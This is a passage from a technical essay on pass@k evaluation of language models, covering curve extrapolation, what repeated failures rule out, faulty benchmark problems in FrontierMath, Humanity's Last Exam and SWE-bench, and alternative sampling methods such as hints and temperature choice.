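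Running the model on more problems does not remove the ambiguity. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that even with an unlimited supply of problems of the same kind, n attempts per problem determine pass@1 up to pass@n but, except in special cases, not pass@k for any larger k. For example, they construct two distributions of p that produce identical frequencies for the number of successes in 64 attempts. The unsolved share falls as 1/(k+1), a power law, under one distribution but eventually falls exponentially under the other.

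They then measured how much this matters on real benchmarks. They treated the success rates from Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts as the true values of p. They then calculated the highest and lowest shares of problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts that would be compatible with perfect knowledge of the results of 16 or 64 attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
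|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The narrow ranges in the last column assume that we know the exact frequency of every possible number of successes, which would take an enormous number of problems. A benchmark of ordinary size adds chance variation, which these ranges leave out. Singh and Singh give a deliberately crude method for calculating a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time. For Llama-3-8B on MATH with 16 attempts per problem, the method typically puts the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts between almost zero and 42%.

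### Forecasts from a beta distribution

Forecasting pass@k beyond n attempts requires an assumption about the distribution of p. The simplest method makes one implicitly by calculating pass@k for every k up to n, fitting a straight line to the points on logarithmic axes and extending it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and some are more precise than others. In addition, a power law holds only for large k, so a line fitted to the early part of the curve may have the wrong slope.

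Their alternative, called a beta-binomial fit, fits a beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. The counts might be, for example, 0 successes in 20 attempts on one problem and 13 in 20 on another. The method picks the two parameters that make all the observed counts together most probable, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. A problem with no successes in 20 attempts counts as evidence that p is small, but doesn't force the estimate to zero.

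They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Problems that the model solves quickly soon stop receiving attempts, so most of the budget goes to the hard ones. This allocation makes sense because pass@1000 is practically the same whether a problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75. For a simple estimator, Kazdan and colleagues calculate that the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For pass@1000, most attempts would ideally go to problems with a p near 0.0005, if these were known in advance.

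Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on Brown and colleagues' MATH and CodeContests data. They compared forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts with values measured from 10,000 attempts per problem. The straight-line method often predicted pass rates above 100%. An earlier beta fit by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the observed success rates into bins, consistently underestimated pass rates at large k. The new method was the most accurate for nearly every k and budget. For some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others', so its typical error was less than a third as large.

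Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate the effect of allocating attempts adaptively on the real data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from it. They did show the effect on an artificial benchmark where half the problems had a p of 0.3 and half had a p of 0, so the curve can never pass 50%. With equal numbers of attempts per problem, the forecast for pass@1000 was too high because the fit could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. With adaptive allocation, nearly all the later attempts went to the impossible problems, and the error shrank quickly. But a beta distribution cannot place a group of problems at exactly zero, so its forecast still approaches 100% as k grows, whatever the data.

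Singh and Singh independently checked the beta-binomial fit using the exact results of 64 attempts, so any error had to come from the assumed shape of the distribution.

| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, best estimate | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

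(The estimate for CodeContests is lower than the 71.3% in the earlier table because 87 of the 140 problems had no successes in 10,000 attempts. Here Singh and Singh gave those problems a very small p instead of zero.)

These forecasts of pass@1000 are all within about four percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. Their estimates of the fraction left unsolved are much worse in relative terms, and the one for GSM8K is about 200 times too low. One GSM8K problem had a p of 0.0013, while all the others were above 0.2. A smooth curve fitted to so many easy problems gives almost no weight to the possibility of a single very hard one.

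### Curves of recent reasoning models

Schaeffer, Levi, Kazdan, Singh and their colleagues all relied on the mathematics and programming samples that Brown and colleagues published in 2024. There is much less evidence on whether the same fits work for current reasoning models. An easy benchmark leaves little to extrapolate. Meir and colleagues gave no exponent for OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on HumanEval, because it solved almost all the problems within a few rounds.

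Harder benchmarks leave more room for pass@k to rise. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports results for 20 model configurations on 120 recent math competition problems, with 80 attempts per problem. The median pass@k rose from 56.5% with one attempt to 82.1% with 80. If the unsolved share followed a power law over this whole range, b would be about 0.2, lower than in Levi's fits, but two points are not enough to show that the curve is a power law.

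Decugis and colleagues measured a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Meta on 454 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After ordinary RLVR, it solved 62.0% with one attempt and 85.0% with 200. They also found that success rates on the training problems clustered near 0% and 100%.

A beta distribution can take that form, and one with b = 0.17 comes close to the measured curve. So does one with b = 0.37 and a ceiling of 88%:

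| Attempts | Measured | b = 0.17, no ceiling | b = 0.37, ceiling of 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| 100 | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 200 | 85.0% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| 10,000 | not measured | 92.5% | 87.2% |

Up to 200 attempts, the two versions differ by at most two percentage points. At 10,000 attempts, the first leaves 7.5% of the problems unsolved and the second leaves 12.8%. Nearly all of the problems left unsolved in the second version would remain so with any number of attempts. Only more attempts per problem could show which version is closer to the truth. Some later studies of reasoning models do measure pass@k directly, up to k = 4,096.

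## What does it mean when every attempt fails?

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, its estimated pass@k is zero for every k up to the number of attempts. The true probability of success on each attempt, p, may still be above zero. More failures lower the highest plausible value of p, but no finite number brings it to zero.

### How much n failures rule out

All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the p at which this probability equals 5%. With any higher p, a run of n failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit

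p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is ln 20 rounded up, and the approximation is a little too high when n is small.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 132 | 2.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

These limits are weak enough that a second batch of n attempts could still be likely to solve the problem. If p were right at the limit, the chance would be 95%. For example, a model that has failed 132 times could still have a p of 2.2%, and it would then very probably succeed at least once in the next 132 attempts.

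The best estimate of p can be much lower than the 3/n upper limit. In Levi's fitted model of Llama-3-8B on MATH, problems still unsolved after 132 attempts have an average p of about 0.25%, roughly a ninth of the 2.3% limit. Unlike the limit, this estimate depends on how p is distributed across the benchmark's problems.

### Problems chosen because a model failed them

The 3/n limit works for a problem that someone picked before seeing any results. But researchers often run a model on many problems first, then pick out the ones it never solved and call them beyond its reach. Some of those will be problems the model can solve but failed on every attempt by chance.

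On a problem with p = 0.005, a model fails 128 times in a row 53% of the time. A fresh set of 128 attempts then has a 47% chance of solving it, because earlier failures have no effect on later attempts. Suppose a collection has 100 problems like this and 100 with p = 0. After 128 attempts at each, about 153 remain unsolved, 53 from the first group and all 100 from the second. If the same model makes another 128 attempts at each of those 153, it will solve about 25. Its score on the selected set rises from 0% to 16% without any change in the model.

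The share of unsolved problems that a second batch of attempts solves depends on how many problems have a small probability p of being solved in one attempt. If the share still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b), as it roughly was on several benchmarks, then after n attempts, another n will solve a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) of the remaining problems, regardless of n. That fraction is 21% for b = 0.34 and 13% for b = 0.2.

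This matters for benchmarks made of problems that a model has failed. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built one to test whether further training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They started with 53,682 competition problems and kept those with whole-number answers that a checker could read reliably. Of these, they kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reasoning model, had failed in all 16 attempts. They also required at least one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, to reproduce the official answer within two attempts, which removed most problems with wrong answer keys. They then ran 21 open models on the remaining 184 problems, with 1,024 attempts per model on each problem. For 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt, and for 41, all 11 models that they classed as base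 models did.

The problems are ordinary school-competition mathematics. GPT-5 rated how difficult they would be for people on a ten-point scale. The median rating was 4, and none of the 41 problems that were hardest for the models received a rating above 6.5.

For each trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted how many of its base model's failures it could solve within 1,024 attempts:

| Base model | Trained model | Base model's failures | Solved by the trained model |
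|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

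The first four trained models come from reinforcement learning, and the last two learned from long solutions written by a stronger model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call these percentages expansion rates and treat every solved problem as an expansion of what the base model could do. This assumes that the base model scores zero on these problems. It did in the 1,024 attempts they used to select the problems, but it might solve some in another 1,024.

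Their selection procedure gives some idea of what a rerun would show. The 7B DeepSeek model had failed each of the 184 candidate problems 16 times. Given 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 85 of them, or 46%, though better answer checking in the later stage may account for some of this. If the unsolved share kept falling at the same rate with each doubling of attempts, another 1,024 attempts would solve about 10% of the remaining 99.

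A similar rebound in the 1.5B model would account for all the gains of DeepScaleR and the two Nemotron models. Skywork solved 21 problems, about twice the rebound expected for its base model, and the Qwen3 results are far too high to explain this way. The correction therefore supports the main conclusion of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that these reinforcement-learning methods made few new problems solvable. It also counts against treating each solved problem as a new ability. A base model with p = 0.0005 has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and training that only tripled p would give it a 78% chance of at least one success in the next 1,024 attempts.

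The remedy is to run the base model again on the selected problems and compare the trained model with that second score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tell users to measure the base model first, although they expect a score near zero.

### FrontierMath: 32 runs and an estimated ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems written by experts. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing them. The research institute Epoch AI runs the benchmark, with funding from OpenAI.

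Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes an attempt to find out how far repeated attempts could go. In October 2025, the best score in a single run of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on all of them 32 times:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Pass@k | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
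| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gain shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling. If that continued, going from 32 to 64 attempts would add half a point and further doublings would add nothing, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. The gains also shrank as a share of the problems still unsolved, from 8% at the first doubling to 2.5% at the last. One would expect this if many of the remaining problems had a p of zero or far below 1/32. Epoch AI acknowledged that a very slowly rising curve with no ceiling would look the same.

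As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. For each of the ten, 132 failures put p below 2.2% with 95% confidence.

The same arithmetic applies to the sample of problems. Zero solved out of ten is compatible with up to about a quarter of the 125 never-solved problems being solvable within 100 more attempts. That would be some 30 problems, or 10% of the benchmark, though the test does rule out the possibility that most of the 125 are solvable within that many attempts.

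The result also does little to rule out a very small p. Epoch AI would still count a problem as within reach if p were about 0.001, which is roughly the chance of getting ten steps right when each has a 50% chance. Even if p had been that small but not zero for all ten problems, there would have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed.

Epoch AI then pooled the GPT-5 results with every other FrontierMath run it had, 127 runs in all. Together, the models solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that none of the other runs solved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. It was the only system in the pool that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results from the literature.

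Epoch AI extended the curves for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and estimated that more runs of these two models would add at most 7 percentage points. It allowed another 6 for the remaining models. This gave a ceiling of 70%, which Epoch AI called partly guesswork. When FrontierMath came out, its makers estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI now allowed for 10%, which left about 20% of the benchmark as sound problems that the models of the time could not solve.

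### What the audit changed

The allowance for faulty problems turned out to be much too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the share of problems with "small but critical" errors at 42%.

According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. Ten problems in Tiers 1 to 3 are public, so at least 118 of the 290 private problems in the October study needed correction or removal.

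Epoch AI's counts do not separate solved problems from unsolved ones, so the number of faulty problems among the 125 that no model had solved is unknown. If the faults had been spread evenly, about 51 of the 125 would have been faulty. The true number is probably higher, since models are unlikely to match a wrong answer key. Based on the counts, nearly all of the unsolved problems could have been faulty, in which case GPT-5's curve flattened mostly because of the benchmark. But a model can still be marked correct on a faulty problem if it reads an ambiguous question as the author did or makes the same mistake as the author.

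Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, led on the corrected version when it came out, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. These scores are not directly comparable with those of October 2025, because the problems had changed as well as the models. Epoch AI noted that all models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed similar. The 70% ceiling is in doubt because so many of the failures behind it may have been errors in the problems. Later scores above 70% do not refute it, since it was an estimate for the models of 2025.

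FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a list of never-solved problems can go out of date. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* counted 17 of the 48 private problems as solved at least once by any model. Epoch AI had just found that faults in two problems had hidden correct answers. One fault was in the grading program, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model versions that had answered that problem correctly but got no credit.

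The count had risen to 20 by the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, for a pass@10 of 38%, and one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before.

By September 2026, every problem in the corrected Tier 4 had been solved by at least one model, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The article adds that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to the intended one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on Tier 4 as 98%, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems left after the audit. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025,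 all models together had solved three problems.

### Why faulty problems collect among the failures

A few faulty problems can account for a large share of a good model's failures. Suppose 10 out of 100 problems have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 80 of the 90 sound ones. Faulty problems then make up half of its 20 failures. If a better model solves 88 of the sound problems, the share rises to 10 out of 12. More attempts also raise the share, because the model solves more of the sound problems while the faulty ones remain. In Brown and colleagues' data, the one GSM8K problem still unsolved after 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer key.

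In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and models review all 2,500 questions and official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected another 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689, often because a question relied on unstated assumptions or needed specialist knowledge they lacked.

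One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. It asked what share of the drafted tokens would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because of small numerical differences between the two computations. In theory the share is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly would have failed on every attempt.

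Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or official answer Zhai and colleagues had changed. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 8% to 47%. Over the whole benchmark, the average gain was 7 to 10 points. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers used model answers as supporting evidence for corrections, although experts made the final decisions.

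In programming the checker is usually a set of tests, and tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults that engineers had already screened once for unfair tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

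- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular details of the implementation and rejected other correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other defects.

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that fixes the bug perfectly still fails unless it happens to choose that name. Its p is then the chance of guessing the name, regardless of its programming skill.

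OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% figure indicates how much of a list of difficult problems can be defective, not the fault rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 defective problems put that overall rate at 16% or more of the 500.

Success on such a problem can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not mention, and the software version that introduced that parameter. The model had apparently memorized the real fix from its training data.

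OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems and a proof checker

A formal proof checker removes the danger of a wrong answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used one called Lean to test models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult. A model can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture, so false conjectures are still solvable. A task would be impossible only if Lean's axioms were too weak to prove or disprove the conjecture.

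Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and with changes to the software around the model. Over all attempts, including the original run, it solved five:

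| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on graphs that are nearly two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on primes dividing sums of pairs of numbers | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees contained in graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
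| 571, on how many edges a graph can have while avoiding a smaller graph | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The only two problems Astra solved every time were the two solved in the original run. Adamczewski and Bloom judged on first inspection that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1, which dates from 1931, were essentially the same.

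Astra completed two to five attempts on each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them. For any one conjecture this is very weak evidence, because three failures are consistent with p as high as 63%, and five with p as high as 45%. Problems 548 and 571 could easily have been among the failures, since three attempts at a problem with p = 1/3 all fail 30% of the time.

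The 172 failures say more about the group. If all 56 conjectures had the same p, it would have to be below about 1.7%. They need not all be equally hard, and one conjecture with p = 1/3 could well be hiding among them. But if there were three, each with three attempts, Astra would have missed all of them only about 3% of the time. So there are probably few conjectures left that it would solve in a handful of further attempts under similar conditions. (The conditions varied, which makes these figures approximate.)

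All these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Solving problems 74 and 126 ten times cost less than $2,000 in total, so nearly all the money went on the other conjectures. Attempts at those produced three more solutions, one of which had already appeared in the original run. A mistake about Astra's prices let each attempt in the original run spend almost twice the intended $300. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count Astra's disproof of problem 1, which cost $405, towards the score.

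Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300. All of them would have counted as failures under the official budget, so p could have looked like zero for three problems the model solved. Formalization also uses up part of the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines were needed because the solution relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes formalizing it.

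### How to tell the explanations apart

When every attempt at a problem fails, the chance of success on each attempt may be too small to show up in the number of attempts made, the model may lack an ability it needs, the problem or its checker may be faulty, or a limit on tokens or tools may stop the model before it can finish. The limits are a sensible place to start, because the records of the failed attempts show how each one ended. If many attempts stopped at the token limit, researchers can raise it and run the model again.

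Epoch AI tested GPT-5 on FrontierMath with two token budgets. With the usual 100,000 tokens, the model scored 25% and ran over on 3% of the problems. With ten times as many, it never ran over and scored 29%, although chance alone can make two single runs differ by a few points. An attempt that ends at the limit may have failed for another reason, since a model with no useful idea may also keep working until its budget is gone. All 66 of Astra's failures in the original Erdős run used up the money allotted. Only a run with a larger budget can show whether the limit caused the failure. A missing tool, such as web search, can be tested the same way, by adding it and changing nothing else.

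Finding faulty problems requires solving them independently. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used stronger models for this, and the audits of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam combined models with human experts. If several different models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key should be rechecked. Agreement among one model's attempts is weaker evidence, because a model often repeats the same mistake.

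The checker needs to be tested on correct answers written in different ways. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found checkers that read only the first answer in a solution, so a model that wrote 20 and then corrected itself to 25 failed even though 25 was right. Other checkers rejected a correct answer because the word "Answer" did not precede it. A model that always writes its answers in a form the checker rejects will fail every attempt. With formal proofs, the remaining risk is that the Lean statement does not match the intended problem. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an automated system had written for the Erdős benchmark, and Epoch AI was seeking further expert review.

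If the limits and the problem are sound, more attempts can reveal a small p, but it takes about 3,000 failures to lower the upper limit on p to 0.1%. At $300 per attempt, that would cost $900,000 for one Erdős conjecture. For problems that divide into steps, it is cheaper to supply the correct intermediate results and measure the success rate on each step, as Wang, Li and colleagues did with their algebra problems. A few dozen attempts at each step can be enough to estimate a p near 0.001, even without a complete solution.

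A missing ability is the hardest explanation to establish, because no number of failures can prove that p is zero. The case is stronger if the model always fails one particular step, even when given everything else it needs, and another model solves the whole problem under the same limits and with the same checker. Even then, the result applies only to the way the model was sampled, and a different prompt or search method might lead it to a solution.

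## Can a different way of attempting solve what repeated sampling misses?

Because p depends on the prompt, the temperature and the token limit, a model that fails every independent attempt at a problem may still solve it some other way.

A new method has to solve more of the problems that repeated sampling missed than a second batch of ordinary attempts would with the same compute. A few successes aren't enough, because the second batch would also solve some of those problems.

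### Deterministic runs with altered activations

Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hard or Just Unreached?* that random sampling misses some solutions a model can reach. They tested four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 problems each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. Each model made six attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.7, which left between 5% and 44% of the problems unsolved.

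Zhou and colleagues then ran the model six times on every unsolved problem, without random sampling. In the first run, the model chose the most probable token at each step. Repeating that would produce the same answer, so in the other five runs they changed the model's internal values. A language model passes the prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. At layer 26, they overwrote the numbers for the prompt's last token, with zeros in one run, random values in another and a shuffled copy of the original values in a third. The model then wrote its answer from this altered state, again choosing the most probable token at each step.

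Together, the six deterministic runs solved 10% to 29% of the problems that all six samples had missed. The unaltered run alone solved at most 9% of them. The highest figures, 25% to 29%, all come from MMLU-Pro, where six random guesses among ten options would include the right one 47% of the time. On MATH, the range was 10% to 15%.

What the main experiment lacks is a second batch of six samples. An appendix does include up to three extra samples per problem, which allows a rough comparison:

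| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after six samples | Solved by extra samples | Solved by three deterministic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, MMLU-Pro | 322 | 45 (three samples) | 55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro | 336 | 70 (three samples) | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 291 | 21 (two samples) | 22 |

Most of the 10% to 29% therefore looks like what further attempts would ordinarily solve. Each extra sample solved fewer new problems than the one before, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that more sampling would help little. But this decline happens on any benchmark with a mix of easy and hard problems.

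Zhou and colleagues also ran a fairer test, replacing one sample with one deterministic run with altered activations, so the total number of runs stayed the same. With a single type of alteration, fixed in advance, this solved an average of 1.66 more problems per 1,000. The altered runs therefore solve some problems that samples miss, but very few. The models were also small, with only six attempts per problem, and Zhou and colleagues say that success with altered activations does not mean the unmodified model would solve the same problems in ordinary use.

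### Hints before answers

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 difficult mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts, then gave the same model a second batch of 128 attempts at each. It solved 19.0% of the problems. Using ten times as many fresh attempts, they estimated that it would solve 19.5% on average in 128 attempts.

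In the alternative method, a language model first writes up to ten hints for the problem. The 32B model then makes its 128 attempts with one hint in each prompt, so if there are ten hints, each gets 12 or 13 attempts. The attempts are independent of one another once the hints are fixed.

| What the prompt contained besides the problem | Solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0% |
| One of ten general hints, such as "work backwards" | 22.6% |
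| Hints written for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints from an untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Hints from the 32B model itself | 33.8% |
| Hints from a trained 7B model | 39.2% |

The 32B model's own hints give the clearest evidence that a different way of attempting can help. With them, the model solved 33.8% of the problems, compared with 19.0% for plain repeated sampling, with no further training and practically the same amount of computation. The model was therefore able to solve some of the problems that plain repeated sampling missed at that budget.

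Training the small model to write better hints helped further. Labiad and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the 32B model's success rate when given the best hint on the list. The trained model's hints are more specific. One problem is to count the ways to give 25 identical balls to five jugglers who can hold at most seven each. The untrained model suggested the multinomial theorem, while the trained one wrote out the polynomial for one juggler and said to raise it to the fifth power. A separate check found the final answer in only 0.44% of the hints.

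A hint concentrates attempts on one approach, which can help or hurt. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success without hints, 128 attempts have a 12% chance of solving the problem. If those attempts are split evenly among ten hints, nine of which never lead to a solution, only the 13 or so attempts that use the tenth hint can succeed. They have a 49% chance if that hint raises p to 0.05, but only a 6% chance if it raises p to 0.005, which is worse than using no hints. In general, hints help if the average of −ln(1 − p) over the hints is higher than its value without them.

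Several hints are better than one because nobody knows in advance which will work. When Labiad and colleagues used one randomly chosen trained hint for all 128 attempts, the model solved 22.7% of the problems. With ten hints, it solved 39.8%, although pass@1 barely changed.

The gains were also uneven across problems. Trained hints raised pass@1 from 0.23% to 2.18%. If each attempt had a 2.18% chance of success on every problem, 128 attempts would have solved 94% of the problems, but they solved only 39%. The hints must have made some problems much easier and left most of the others too hard to solve in 128 attempts.

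Writing the hints takes less than 0.3% as much compute as the 128 attempts. Training took a lot of compute, however, because each of its 200 steps scored 64 problems with 1,024 attempts each, for a total of over 13 million attempts. The same hint writer also helped another model without further training, raising Llama-3.3-70B from 26.2% to 34.3% on these problems.

Wang and colleagues, whose experiments with solution sketches showed how much depends on the initial idea, built an earlier system on the same principle. It had the model list observations about a programming problem, combine them into different plans and write a program from each. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 77.0% of LiveCodeBench problems within 200 attempts, compared with 60.6% for ordinary repeated sampling.

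Such comparisons depend on how well the baseline is tuned. Labiad and colleagues repeated an earlier hint experiment on MATH-500 and found that the original baseline's settings restricted it to the most probable tokens. Once they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 and loosened the other restriction, plain sampling did slightly better than the hints in nearly every combination of models.

### Temperature and hardness

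Raising the temperature increases p on problems that the model rarely solves at a low temperature, and decreases it where the model already favours the correct answer. Orly and colleagues tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero the model always gives the same answer, so p is either 0 or 1. In nearly all the resulting curves, p either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell as the output turned into nonsense.

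A problem of the first kind can easily end up on a list of failures. If the model always solves it at temperature zero but only 30% of the time at 0.7, there is a 12% chance that six samples at 0.7 will all fail. Some of the problems that Zhou and colleagues' models solved in the unaltered deterministic run may have been like this.

Because p varies with temperature, Orly and colleagues define a problem's overall hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success at the best temperature for that problem. If p is 0.01 at one temperature and peaks at 0.02 at another, the hardness is about 50, even though reaching the same chance at the first temperature takes about 100 attempts.

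They also measured the range of temperatures at which p is at least half its peak. As problems get harder, this range narrows and fewer problems of the same hardness share a suitable temperature. Both decline slowly, each by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in hardness. The average best temperature also varies with hardness.

Spreading attempts over several temperatures solves more problems only if the problems need sufficiently different temperatures. Suppose two problems each have a peak p of 0.02, at different temperatures, and each is impossible at the other's best temperature. With 100 attempts per problem, making 50 at each temperature gives a 64% chance of solving each problem. If both have a p of 0.012 at some temperature in between, making all 100 attempts there gives a 70% chance. Using two temperatures is better only if the compromise lowers p to less than about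 half its peak. Orly and colleagues found that, for most problems of similar hardness, the temperatures that work overlap enough to keep p above that threshold.

The best possible mix of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Choosing one temperature to suit k recovered much of that advantage. This works because problems whose hardness is far from k have little influence on the choice, which is known as the Goldilocks effect. A temperature chosen for the best pass@1 can therefore give a lower pass@100 than the model would reach at another temperature.

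### More attempts or longer ones

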